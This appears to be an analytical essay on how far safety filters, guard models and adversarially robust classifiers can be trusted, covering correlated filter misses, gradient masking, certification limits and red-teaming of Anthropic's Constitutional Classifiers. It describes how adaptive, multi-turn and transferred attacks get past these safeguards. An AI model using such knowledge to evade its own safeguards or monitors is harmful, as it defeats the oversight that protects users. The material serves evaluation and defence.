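| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 58–59% | 47–55% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
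| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard's drop remains after this correction, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's published drop of 26 points disappears, because the model caught roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Young's statement that all the models degraded substantially on new attacks is therefore too strong.

With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain a drop of more than 50 points. How the prompts were written is a bigger concern. Young acknowledges that writing new prompts for the study may have favoured attack styles expected to succeed. More than half use one of two disguises, a research project or a business enquiry, so they amount to fewer than 145 independent tests.

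Some of the labels are also debatable. The annotators agreed closely with one another, but their agreement doesn't show whether a guard model's policy covers a given prompt. The examples include "What household chemicals should never be mixed together?" and a request for a late refund from a customer whose grandmother has died. Judging by the error rates, at least nine of the ten prompts in each of these two groups counted as harmful. A guard model that allowed them may have been applying its own policy correctly.

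Young suggests that the guard models may have seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the data can't prove it. The new prompts are also less blatant than the public ones, which could cause the same drop. Testing the models on unseen prompts as blunt as the public ones would help separate the two explanations.

Young recommends choosing a guard model by how little its performance drops on new prompts. This measure has the same weakness as a low transfer rate, because a model that already misses every harmful prompt can't miss more on new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and misclassified 34% of the harmless ones. A guard model's performance also depends on how an operator sets it up. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy on the same prompts ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on which of seven instruction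 templates Young used.

### What a second filter buys

Operators often respond to such weaknesses by adding another filter. Suppose two filters each miss 5% of violating texts, and a text gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, 5% × 5% = 0.25% of violating texts get through, or one in 400. If the second filter instead misses 40% of the violating texts that the first one misses, 5% × 40% = 2% get through, or one in 50. The second filter is still useful because it stops 60% of the violating texts that the first one misses, but it would stop 95% if their misses were independent.

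Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, write the general case as

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the filters' miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The 2% in the example corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint miss rate from 0.25% to 0.73%, almost three times the figure for independent filters.

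Two filters can make correlated errors without sharing any design or training data, because some texts are hard for all filters to classify. Suppose 10% of violating texts are hard, each filter misses 45% of those and about 0.6% of the rest, and the filters' misses are independent within each group. Each filter then misses about 5% of violating texts overall. Both filters miss the same 2% or so (0.1 × 0.45²), almost all of them hard texts. Replacing one filter with another company's product would not reduce this overlap if the same texts were just as hard for the new filter.

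A second filter also adds false positives. If each filter blocks 1% of harmless texts, the pair blocks up to 2%. A fair test therefore compares the pair with a single filter whose threshold is set to block 2% of harmless texts too. If that single filter misses only 2% of violating texts, adding the second filter gains nothing.

The formula applies only when both filters see the same text. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that researchers often attack each filter separately and compare which harmful requests get past each one. Both filters may fail on the same request because the attacker found a different wording for each, even though each filter would have caught the wording that got past the other. The comparison therefore doesn't establish whether any single text gets past both.

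### How often language models fail together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often when wrong, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

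The 60% can't replace the 40% in the stacking calculation, because it measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Two filters that both wrongly allow a text always give the same wrong answer, since only one is possible. The study does suggest that the two most accurate models from different companies may be less independent than they seem.

Kim and colleagues also found that a model used to grade others overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. If researchers use a language model to decide which texts a guard model should have blocked, they may similarly miss errors that the two models share.

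Voting among models does not remove shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. In the study, at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but voting does not identify which one. A set of filters that blocks text when any one of them flags it would catch harmful text that only one filter detects, but it would also block everything that any filter flags by mistake. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) found that all three members of an ensemble gave the same wrong answer to about 6% of medical questions.

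*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to measuring the 40% in the example. Yang tested filters that decide whether an AI agent may carry out a proposed action, such as deleting a database. Some filters were language models acting as judges, and one was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The test included 560 actions that a filter should block.

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
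| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

About half of what passed one judge also passed the other, which is worse than the 40% in the example. The rules missed only about an eighth of what the judge missed. Using judges from different companies did not help much. Where Yang had reliable records of the model versions, the misses of judges from different companies overlapped about as much as those of judges from the same company.

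A filter's performance on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to other filters. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that three judges together had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of the harmful actions on its own but caught a few that three judges had missed.

These results concern agent actions, not moderated text, and no attacker adapted to the filters. Yang does not claim that the rules and the judges are independent, because there were too few data to establish that. The rules missed 53% of harmful actions in a separate collection they weren't written for. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, so the joint miss rate of 1.3% holds only for people who are not trying to evade the rules.

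Measured miss rates also depend on how referrals to human review are counted. One judge often referred actions for human review instead of giving a verdict. It missed 1.4% of harmful actions if a referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if it does not, so its value depends on whether someone is available to review them.

### Filters designed to disagree

If separately built filters share errors, a developer can try to make them differ, for instance by training them on different data or by penalising agreement during training. Suppose the developer builds K linear filters whose weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, and each filter gives an input a score of 2. The shortest change that defeats one filter has length 2 and leaves the others' scores untouched, so it does not transfer. An attacker who knows all the filters can add the K changes together for a total length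 of 2√K, so defeating four filters takes a change only twice as long as defeating one.

A test of transfer between members would show the ensemble to be a complete success here, although it is only moderately harder to fool than one filter. Tramèr and colleagues' altered digits are a similar case, where an attacker had to combine two perturbations. Combining changes may be harder in text because each added substitution risks changing the meaning, but that difficulty comes from the limits of the attacker's vocabulary rather than from the filters.

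Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether safeguards with different mechanisms fail on different requests when the attacker adapts to each one. Their seven safeguards for an open chat model included a guard model, two filters based on text statistics and two classifiers that read the chat model's activations. Excluding the guard model, the failures of any two safeguards had a correlation between 0.49 and 0.65.

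Most of this agreement came from the requests, some of which were easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly with no safeguard in place, the outcomes of two such runs correlated at 0.62. Once they accounted for this, the average correlation fell from 0.59 to 0.17. No pair of mechanisms differed measurably from the level without safeguards, so the experiment found no evidence that particular mechanisms share weaknesses or that they are independent.

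Using different mechanisms also helped little when most of them did nothing. One text filter blocked every prompt from one kind of attack and none from another. A second filter never blocked anything, so it added no diversity. The guard model provided most of the protection, cutting the attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. But its effectiveness also depended on the attack, and a different one with a thirtieth of the search budget got through 19% of the time.

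When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the assembled stack, more attacks got through than they had predicted from measuring its members separately, in every comparison precise enough to tell. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with the 60% predicted from those measurements.

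## What a robustness figure or certificate establishes

Any tested robustness figure can turn out too high, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's prediction for their stack of safeguards did. Suppose an image classifier labels 940 of 1,000 test images correctly. One attack, with perturbations limited to size ε, fools it on 300 of these, which leaves a robust accuracy of 64%. Another attack with the same limit fools it on 250, including 100 that survived the first attack. An image counts as correct only if it survives both attacks, so robust accuracy falls to 54%. A third attack could lower the figure further but could never raise it. The worst-case accuracy is the share of images for which no perturbation within the limit causes an error, and here it is at most 54%. A certificate limits the same quantity from below:

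certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tested.

The two limits can be close together. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, lists a small CIFAR-10 network that is correct on 32.64% of images under attack and provably correct on 32.24%, so its worst-case accuracy is known to within 0.4 percentage points. It classifies only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly. The leaderboard's top model is correct on 73.71% of images under attack, but RobustBench lists no proven figure for it, so its worst-case accuracy could be well below that.

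This upper limit applies only to the images tested. In *RobustBench*, the guide to the leaderboard's software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attack one network on 50 CIFAR-10 images. A simple iterative attack leaves 58% correct, and two stronger attacks leave 54% and then 52%. On the leaderboard, the same network scores 59.53% under an even stronger set of attacks. The difference must come from the choice of images, since with only 50, chance can move the result by about 14 points either way.

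### Training against the worst perturbation

Adversarial training is the standard way to raise worst-case accuracy. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed its aim as one formula:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

θ stands for the network's parameters and L for the loss. The inner part searches for the perturbation that most increases the loss on each training image. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss.

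For a linear classifier, the inner part can be solved exactly, because the worst perturbation lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. The two linear classifiers in the earlier example both gave an input a score of 2. Suppose ε is 0.01. The classifier with 100 inputs has absolute weights that sum to 10, so its worst-case score is 1.9. The one with 10,000 inputs has absolute weights that sum to 100, so its worst-case score is 1. On this input, both classifiers have the same loss under ordinary training, but the first has a lower loss under adversarial training.

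A neural network has no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). It works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the limit around the image.
2. Move every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved further than ε from the original.
4. Repeat the last two steps, then train the network on the result.

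In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained against attacks that took ten steps of 2/255 each, within a total limit of 8/255. They estimate that each round of this training takes nine times as much compute as usual.

PGD may miss the worst perturbation. To investigate, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five test images. The perturbations it found were far apart, but their losses were nearly the same, with no extreme values. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, but accepted that isolated, more damaging perturbations might exist. They also described a small worst-case loss as a guarantee that no allowed attack will succeed. This guarantee requires the true maximum loss to be small, and PGD finds only a lower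 bound on that maximum, so resisting PGD does not certify a network.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports that, under the strongest attacks tested, its best CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy and its best MNIST network more than 89%. It also reports that robust networks need to be considerably larger than networks that only have to classify unaltered images.

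### Figures from the leaderboard

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that includes improved versions of PGD. For CIFAR-10 the main limit is 8/255, or eight brightness steps per pixel value. These are four of its entries as of April 2026:

| CIFAR-10 model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
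| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Network in Croce and colleagues' demonstration | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The attacks still spoil about 20 of every 94 images that the best network first classified correctly.

On ImageNet, researchers usually set the limit at 4/255. In early 2024, the record accuracy under AutoAttack was 59.56%, held by a large vision transformer (Swin-L) that scored 78.92% on unaltered images. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) then raised the record by 11.4 points, to about 71%, with a giant transformer trained on a web-scale image collection. These figures are not comparable with those for CIFAR-10, because the ImageNet limit is half as large and ImageNet has 100 times as many classes. They also don't predict the outcome of Wang and colleagues' transfer tests, which allowed changes of 16/255.

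Robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another. Croce and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network classified 74.4% correctly, compared with 22.0% to 38.8% for the three adversarially trained networks. But adversarial training helps on average across the full collection of image damage types that includes this fog.

### Hidden gradients

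Many attacks follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless without moving the decision boundary. Suppose a developer rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.1 before passing the image to the linear classifier with 10,000 inputs. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The fast gradient sign method then leaves the image unchanged, and the classifier appears perfectly robust.

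An attacker can simply ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. A change of 0.021 per pixel, with signs chosen from the weights, pushes about 21% of the pixels over a rounding threshold if their values are evenly spread. Each of those pixels then changes by 0.1 after rounding, and the score falls by

0.21 × 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 2.1.

The change needed without rounding was just over 0.02, so the rounding has added almost no protection.

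Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 that several published image defences had done well because of hidden gradients of this kind. Defensive distillation, which the Boundary Attack defeated using only labels, is a related case. RobustBench therefore generally accepts only defences that have nonzero gradients, use no randomness in their answers and run no optimisation for each input. According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules often only obstruct gradient attacks, although they make an exception for defences with provable guarantees.

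The rules don't catch everything. MeanSparse is an add-on for trained networks that suppresses small variations in their activations around the mean. Under AutoAttack it seemed to improve three leading networks, two for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Testers then replaced the add-on with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, as the attacker in the rounding example does. RobustBench and its CIFAR-100 leaderboard give these results:

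| Network | Without the add-on | With it, AutoAttack | With it, adaptive attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Another leading network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Leading network, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Every gain disappeared, so the results leave no evidence that the add-on helped. They don't prove that it did harm either, because the figures in the second column are also only upper limits.

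AutoAttack is more reliable on conventional networks. Other attacks have pushed accuracy more than 0.2 points below the AutoAttack result for only five of the 99 CIFAR-10 entries. This fits Croce and colleagues' view that a standard test is mostly accurate if the benchmark restricts which defences it accepts, but it isn't strong confirmation, because outsiders may never have designed an attack for many of the other 94.

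Designing an adaptive attack takes time and skill, and a developer's own attempt may be too weak. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr and colleagues, examined defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks on them, and new adaptive attacks still broke many of them. For language models, *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypassed published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections.

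### Direct and transferred attacks

An attacker who knows a model's weights can also use perturbations made on another model, so the best direct attack is at least as strong as any transferred attack within the same perturbation limit. If a transferred attack does better in a test, the direct attack missed perturbations that work, and gradient masking is a likely reason.

One CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench shows this pattern. It is an existing robust network with an added component meant to stabilise its answers. Its accuracy was 71.28% under AutoAttack, but perturbations transferred from the original network lowered it to 64.20%. The original network's robust accuracy is 66.56%, so there is again no sign that the added component helped.

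When the direct attack works properly, a test that uses only transferred perturbations overstates robustness. Mądry and colleagues measured both on their adversarially trained networks:

| Images | Accuracy under transferred attacks | Accuracy under direct attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | More than 95% | More than 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | More than 64% | 46% |

A developer who ran only the transferred attacks on the CIFAR-10 network would have missed a third of its errors. The gap also depends on which transferred attacks are used, as HGD's error range of 1.4% to 98.1% shows.

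Ensemble adversarial training, which Tramèr and colleagues proposed in 2017, can widen this gap. The developer trains a network partly on perturbations made on other models that stay fixed. These perturbations reflect the fixed models' weaknesses, whatever the new network has learned. The inner step of Mądry and colleagues' method instead searches for a new worst perturbation as the network changes.

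In an extreme case, training a linear filter B against perturbations made on another linear filter, A, could turn B's weight vector until it is perpendicular to A's. B would then resist A's perturbations completely, but a direct attack on B might need no larger a change than before. In real networks, resistance to transferred attacks won't be so separate from resistance to direct ones, and training on perturbations from varied source models may remove weaknesses that many networks share. This helps against attackers who rely on similar source models, but measuring the remaining weaknesses requires attacking the trained model directly.

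### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing turns any classifier, called the base classifier, into one whose answers come with certificates. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for the usual version, which works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the image and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.
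2. Classify each copy with the base classifier and return the most common label.
3. From the counts, calculate a lower limit p on the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy this label.
4. If p is above ½, certify that no perturbation with an L2 norm below R = σΦ⁻¹(p) changes the answer.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the certified radius is 0.64.

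The proof considers every base classifier that gives the label to at least 90% of the noisy copies. A perturbation δ moves the centre of the noise, and Cohen and colleagues show that the classifier that loses the most has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. For that classifier, the probability of the label becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 reduces the leading label's share of the vote from 90% to 75% at worst. At a length of 0.64, the share can fall to 50%, and another label could win.

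For a linear base classifier with two labels, the certified radius R equals the margin. If the margin is 2, a noisy copy of the input stays on the correct side with probability Φ(2/σ), so R is σ × 2/σ = 2 at every noise level. For other classifiers, the true margin of the smoothed classifier may be larger than R, because the proof uses only the probability of the label.

Nobody can calculate that probability exactly for a neural network, so step 3 estimates it by sampling. If 930 of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, the probability is at least 0.9 with 99.9% confidence, so the certificate has up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 1,000 copies got the same label, the lower limit on the probability would be only 0.993 at that confidence, and the radius could not exceed 1.23. Certifying a larger radius requires more copies or more noise.

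More noise also makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues report these results for ImageNet:

| L2 radius | Noise σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

The 18-point gap between 67% and 49% consists of images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly but without a large enough certificate. Some of them may have no adversarial example within the radius, so the gap doesn't measure how many attacks would succeed.

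When Cohen and colleagues wrote their paper, smoothing was the only certified defence that worked on full-resolution ImageNet. Exact methods, which determine whether any adversarial example exists within a given perturbation limit, had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations.

### What the certified radius covers

Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 colour image, a change with an L2 norm of 0.64 alters each by

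0.64 × 255 / √150,528 ≈ 0.42 brightness steps.

An image file stores whole steps, so it cannot record a change this small in every value. The certificate is more useful against changes concentrated in a few values. A change of the same length could alter each of 100 values by about 16 steps, or one value by 163.

The usual ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows changes with an L2 norm of up to 6.1, nearly ten times the certified radius. Brightening every pixel by 2/255, which people would hardly notice, already gives an L2 norm of 3.0. The certificate doesn't cover changes this large, though the smoothed classifier might well withstand them.

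Within its radius, the certificate holds against every attack. It makes no difference whether the attacker knows the weights, sends a million queries or prepares the perturbation on another model. This is a stronger result than any test of transfer can provide, but it has several conditions:

- The answer must come from the vote over noisy copies. The base classifier has no certificate of its own.
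- The certificate guarantees that the answer stays the same, and a wrong answer can have one too. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the correct answers.
- The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, so it doesn't rule out a failure in another part of a moderation system.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) points out that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only L2 balls, in which a change of a given length counts equally in every direction. Researchers have developed versions of smoothing for other shapes and proved limits on what it can achieve. A text filter would need a certificate defined over permitted edits instead of distances.

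### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Researchers disagree about how much robustness and ordinary accuracy conflict. The titles of two papers on the leaderboard reflect this: *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) and *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022).

For some data the conflict is unavoidable. Return to the example in which 10,000 faint pixels together predict the label 84% of the time, and an attacker can reverse them by changing each by 0.02. Add a visible feature that matches the label 80% of the time, independently of the pixels, and that the attacker can't change:

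| Classifier | Accuracy without an attack | Accuracy when the attacker reverses the pixels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the visible feature only | 80% | 80% |
| Combines both in the most accurate way | 89% | 31% |

No classifier can guarantee more than 80% accuracy here, because an attacker who changes each pixel by 0.01 can remove all the information in the faint pattern. The most accurate classifier has to use that pattern, so making a classifier robust lowers its accuracy by nine points.

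Real photographs may not involve the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness. People recognise most of them accurately and are not usually misled by tiny changes, which suggests that the features people can see are enough to classify most images. If so, much of the accuracy that robust networks lose is due to too little data or poor training methods.

RobustBench results partly support this. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) trained the same design of network with and without extra data. With the extra data, accuracy rose from 85.29% to 91.10% on unaltered images and from 57.14% to 65.87% under attack. The top model now scores 93.68% on unaltered images, only about one point below the leaderboard's ordinary network.

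That comparison favors the robust model, which was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues put the best ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 100%, roughly six points above the robust model's. Current networks also still trade some accuracy for robustness. Two leaderboard entries that mix an accurate network with a robust one score about 95.2% on unaltered images, and 69.71% and 68.06% under attack. A robust network of the same type as the one in these mixtures scores 93.25% on unaltered images and 70.69% under attack. The mixtures therefore gain about two points of ordinary accuracy and lose about one to three points of robustness.

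### How far scale can raise robustness

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more data could solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, with image generators of varying quality. They then fitted the loss to a formula of this form:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. E remains however large they become, and both B and E depend on the quality of the synthetic images.

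Guided by the fit, Bartoldson and colleagues surpassed the previous best result with 20% less training computation, and a larger run raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 71% to 74%. But the fit also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors of the time. Their best model used just over 10²¹, so this estimate extrapolates over nine orders of magnitude and can easily miss the effect of a better architecture or training method. The researchers say that progress will depend on such improvements more than on scale.

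In a small study, they also showed people images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that people too would agree with the original labels for only about 90% of attacked images. In the other 10% or so, the perturbation had changed what the image appeared to show. For example, one image of a horse no longer looked like a horse to the people shown it.

Such images are not adversarial examples, because their correct label has changed, but the benchmark still marks a classifier wrong for giving the new label. If 10% of the attacked images are invalid and the network is marked wrong on all of them, its 73.71% accuracy corresponds to about 82% on the valid ones. Outdated labels can therefore make a published robust accuracy too low, just as weak attacks can make it too high.

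The proportion of invalid images probably varies with the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite an earlier finding that perturbations made against a robust network fool people more often. The 10% figure may not apply to less robust networks or to smaller perturbation limits.

By April 2026, no later entry on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard had beaten their model's best-known robust accuracy, but the leaderboard lists only submitted models and may not include the best one. Further scaling may still improve robustness on ImageNet, given the 11.4-point gain in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*.

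## From robustness results to deployed safeguards

The people who test a classifier choose the rules of the test, and the people who attack a deployed safeguard don't have to follow them. The step from "this classifier is robust in tests" to "this safeguard is secure" needs four premises:

1. Attackers make the same kinds of changes as the testers.
2. Every tested input has a clear correct label.
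3. Attackers have no more access, time or money than the testers allowed.
4. The safeguard fails only when the classifier makes an error.

### The changes attackers make

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed papers on defences and found more than fifty that used the same rules. The attacker receives a random image and may change it only within a small norm limit. Gilmer and colleagues then looked for a real product whose attackers would need an undetectable change, and found no convincing case. The attackers they consider plausible work under other constraints:

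| Attacker | What the input must preserve | Can the change be obvious? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match | The match has to stay watchable | Yes, because the viewers are on the attacker's side |
| A spammer using image attachments | The advertisement has to get across | Yes, and the spammer can compose the image from scratch |
| A banned person trying to get past face recognition and guards | A real-looking, mostly uncovered face | Only if the guards don't become suspicious |
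| A thief unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition | Nothing | Yes |

Norm limits fit these cases badly. Hardly anyone will notice a picture shifted by one pixel, but the shift changes pixels along an edge between black and white by 255 brightness steps, far more than the 8 steps that RobustBench's main limit for CIFAR-10 allows.

Robust accuracy measured under a small limit on changes to the input is an upper bound on the accuracy an operator can expect against people who can change more. For example, a pirate who can crop a video can also add faint noise to it, so a classifier that fails against faint noise will also fail against this pirate, given the same access. A classifier that withstands the noise may still fail against the crop.

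Attackers may also choose what to submit. Some want to post one particular picture of a person they are harassing, while a troll may settle for getting any objectionable picture onto a social network. If a filter misses 1% of prohibited pictures, a troll who uploads 1,000 of them gets about ten through without altering any. Against the troll, the filter's ordinary miss rate may matter more than its robustness.

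A buyer who compares language models only on single-prompt attacks could choose the wrong one. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes a study in which Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 closed models. The attack success rate for Gemini 3 Pro was about 18% with single prompts and 73% over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single prompts but had the lowest multi-turn rate, about 8%. Grok 4.1 Fast had a multi-turn rate of 88% with its reasoning mode off and roughly half that with it on, so a result for one configuration of a model also may not hold for another.

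### Policies, access and time

Testers may apply a different policy from the operator's. When Anthropic redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model, it published a list of the cybersecurity harms that the model's classifiers should and should not prevent. A tester who counts an answer that the classifiers are not meant to block as a failure disagrees with the policy, and a more robust classifier would not change the result.

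Testers also limit how long they try. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* reports that when the US Government Accountability Office tested four consumer chatbots in 2026, all refused at first, but each gave investigators an attack plan in under 12 hours. A test with one attempt per chatbot would have recorded four refusals. The UK AI Security Institute's automated search also depended on many attempts.

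### Classifier errors and system failures

Gilmer and colleagues discuss an attacker who wants self-driving cars to crash at a junction. Knocking over the stop sign is easier than making the subtle changes to it that research papers often imagine, and it requires no knowledge of machine learning. A more robust sign classifier would not help, because there would be no sign to classify. Signs also sometimes blow over in the wind, so the car's designers have to make the car safe when a sign is missing anyway. If they succeed, a misclassified sign need not cause a crash either.

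A chatbot's classifier is also only one part of a larger system. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* maps five practices that developers use: filtering the training data, further training of the model, monitoring, access control, and evaluation before release. Suppose an attacker needs ten harmful answers to finish a project, and the operator suspends the account at the third blocked request. If each request has the same independent chance of getting past the filter, the attacker's prospects are:

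| Chance that one request gets past the filter | Chance of ten answers before the third block | Chance of at least one answer before the third block |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2% | 87.5% |
| 80% | 56% | 99.2% |
| 95% | 98% | Over 99.9% |

In this example, a filter that misses half of all harmful requests still stops 98% of the long projects, although it would look useless in a robustness test. It does little against someone who needs only one answer, and an attacker who can open new accounts can start again after each suspension. The value of an imperfect filter therefore depends on the attacker's goal and on what the operator does after a block.

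One adversarial example proves that a safeguard's classifier can fail, but not that failures are common, easy to find or harmful, so it doesn't show that the safeguard is useless. Gilmer and colleagues point out that companies already use malware classifiers with known errors, for instance to send suspicious files to the right experts. Such a classifier can also be worth having if attackers could evade it only by changing something that is hard to change.

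The argument from one failure is much stronger for a universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that works on many different harmful requests. Such a jailbreak moves an attacker to the bottom row of the table, and anyone who learns of it can reuse it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that narrower jailbreaks are also dangerous in high-risk fields, which is plausible where a single answer could do great harm.

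### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what is and isn't allowed. The first generation used separate classifiers for inputs and outputs. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, blocking about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic tested its own product and doesn't specify which attacks it used, so the 4.4% doesn't estimate any particular attacker's chances. Participants in a bug bounty programme also found one universal jailbreak.

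Some attacks that got past the first generation also made the model less capable. Its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, fell from 74% to as low as 32%. An attack counted as successful may therefore give the attacker poor help. But the loss varied between attacks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find ones that preserve more of the model's ability.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next version, which classifies each answer together with the conversation that led to it, since an answer can look harmless on its own. In tests with human attackers, this cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but needed 50% more computation. Anthropic therefore added a first stage that needs little computation, a linear probe that computes a weighted sum of the main model's activations. The probe checks all traffic and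 passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger combination of a probe and a separate classifier. The whole system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

Both stages have to flag an exchange before the system refuses it, unlike the stacked filters in the earlier calculation, where either filter could block a text on its own. For example, if the first stage flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second refuses 1% of those, the system refuses only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. The drawback is that a harmful exchange gets through if either stage misses it. If the first stage misses 2% of harmful exchanges and the second misses 3% of the rest, about 5% get through. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, which is acceptable because its false alarms trigger a second check rather than a refusal.

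Anthropic reports more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. The red-teamers made 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as universal only if it got answers to all eight target requests, with as much detail as an undefended model would give.

Anthropic expresses the single vulnerability as a rate of 0.005 per thousand queries. This rate measures how often testers discovered a new vulnerability, and an attacker who already knew the vulnerability could succeed far more often. The 198,000 attempts averaged almost two a minute, so many were probably small variations on the same idea, and they provide less evidence than the same number of separate strategies would.

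### Refusals at scale

According to Anthropic, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which would be 5,000 refusals per ten million harmless requests. The first generation raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 38,000 more refusals per ten million. Cunningham and colleagues describe the 0.05% as a share of production traffic, which would include some harmful requests. If that description is accurate, the number of mistaken refusals is somewhat lower.

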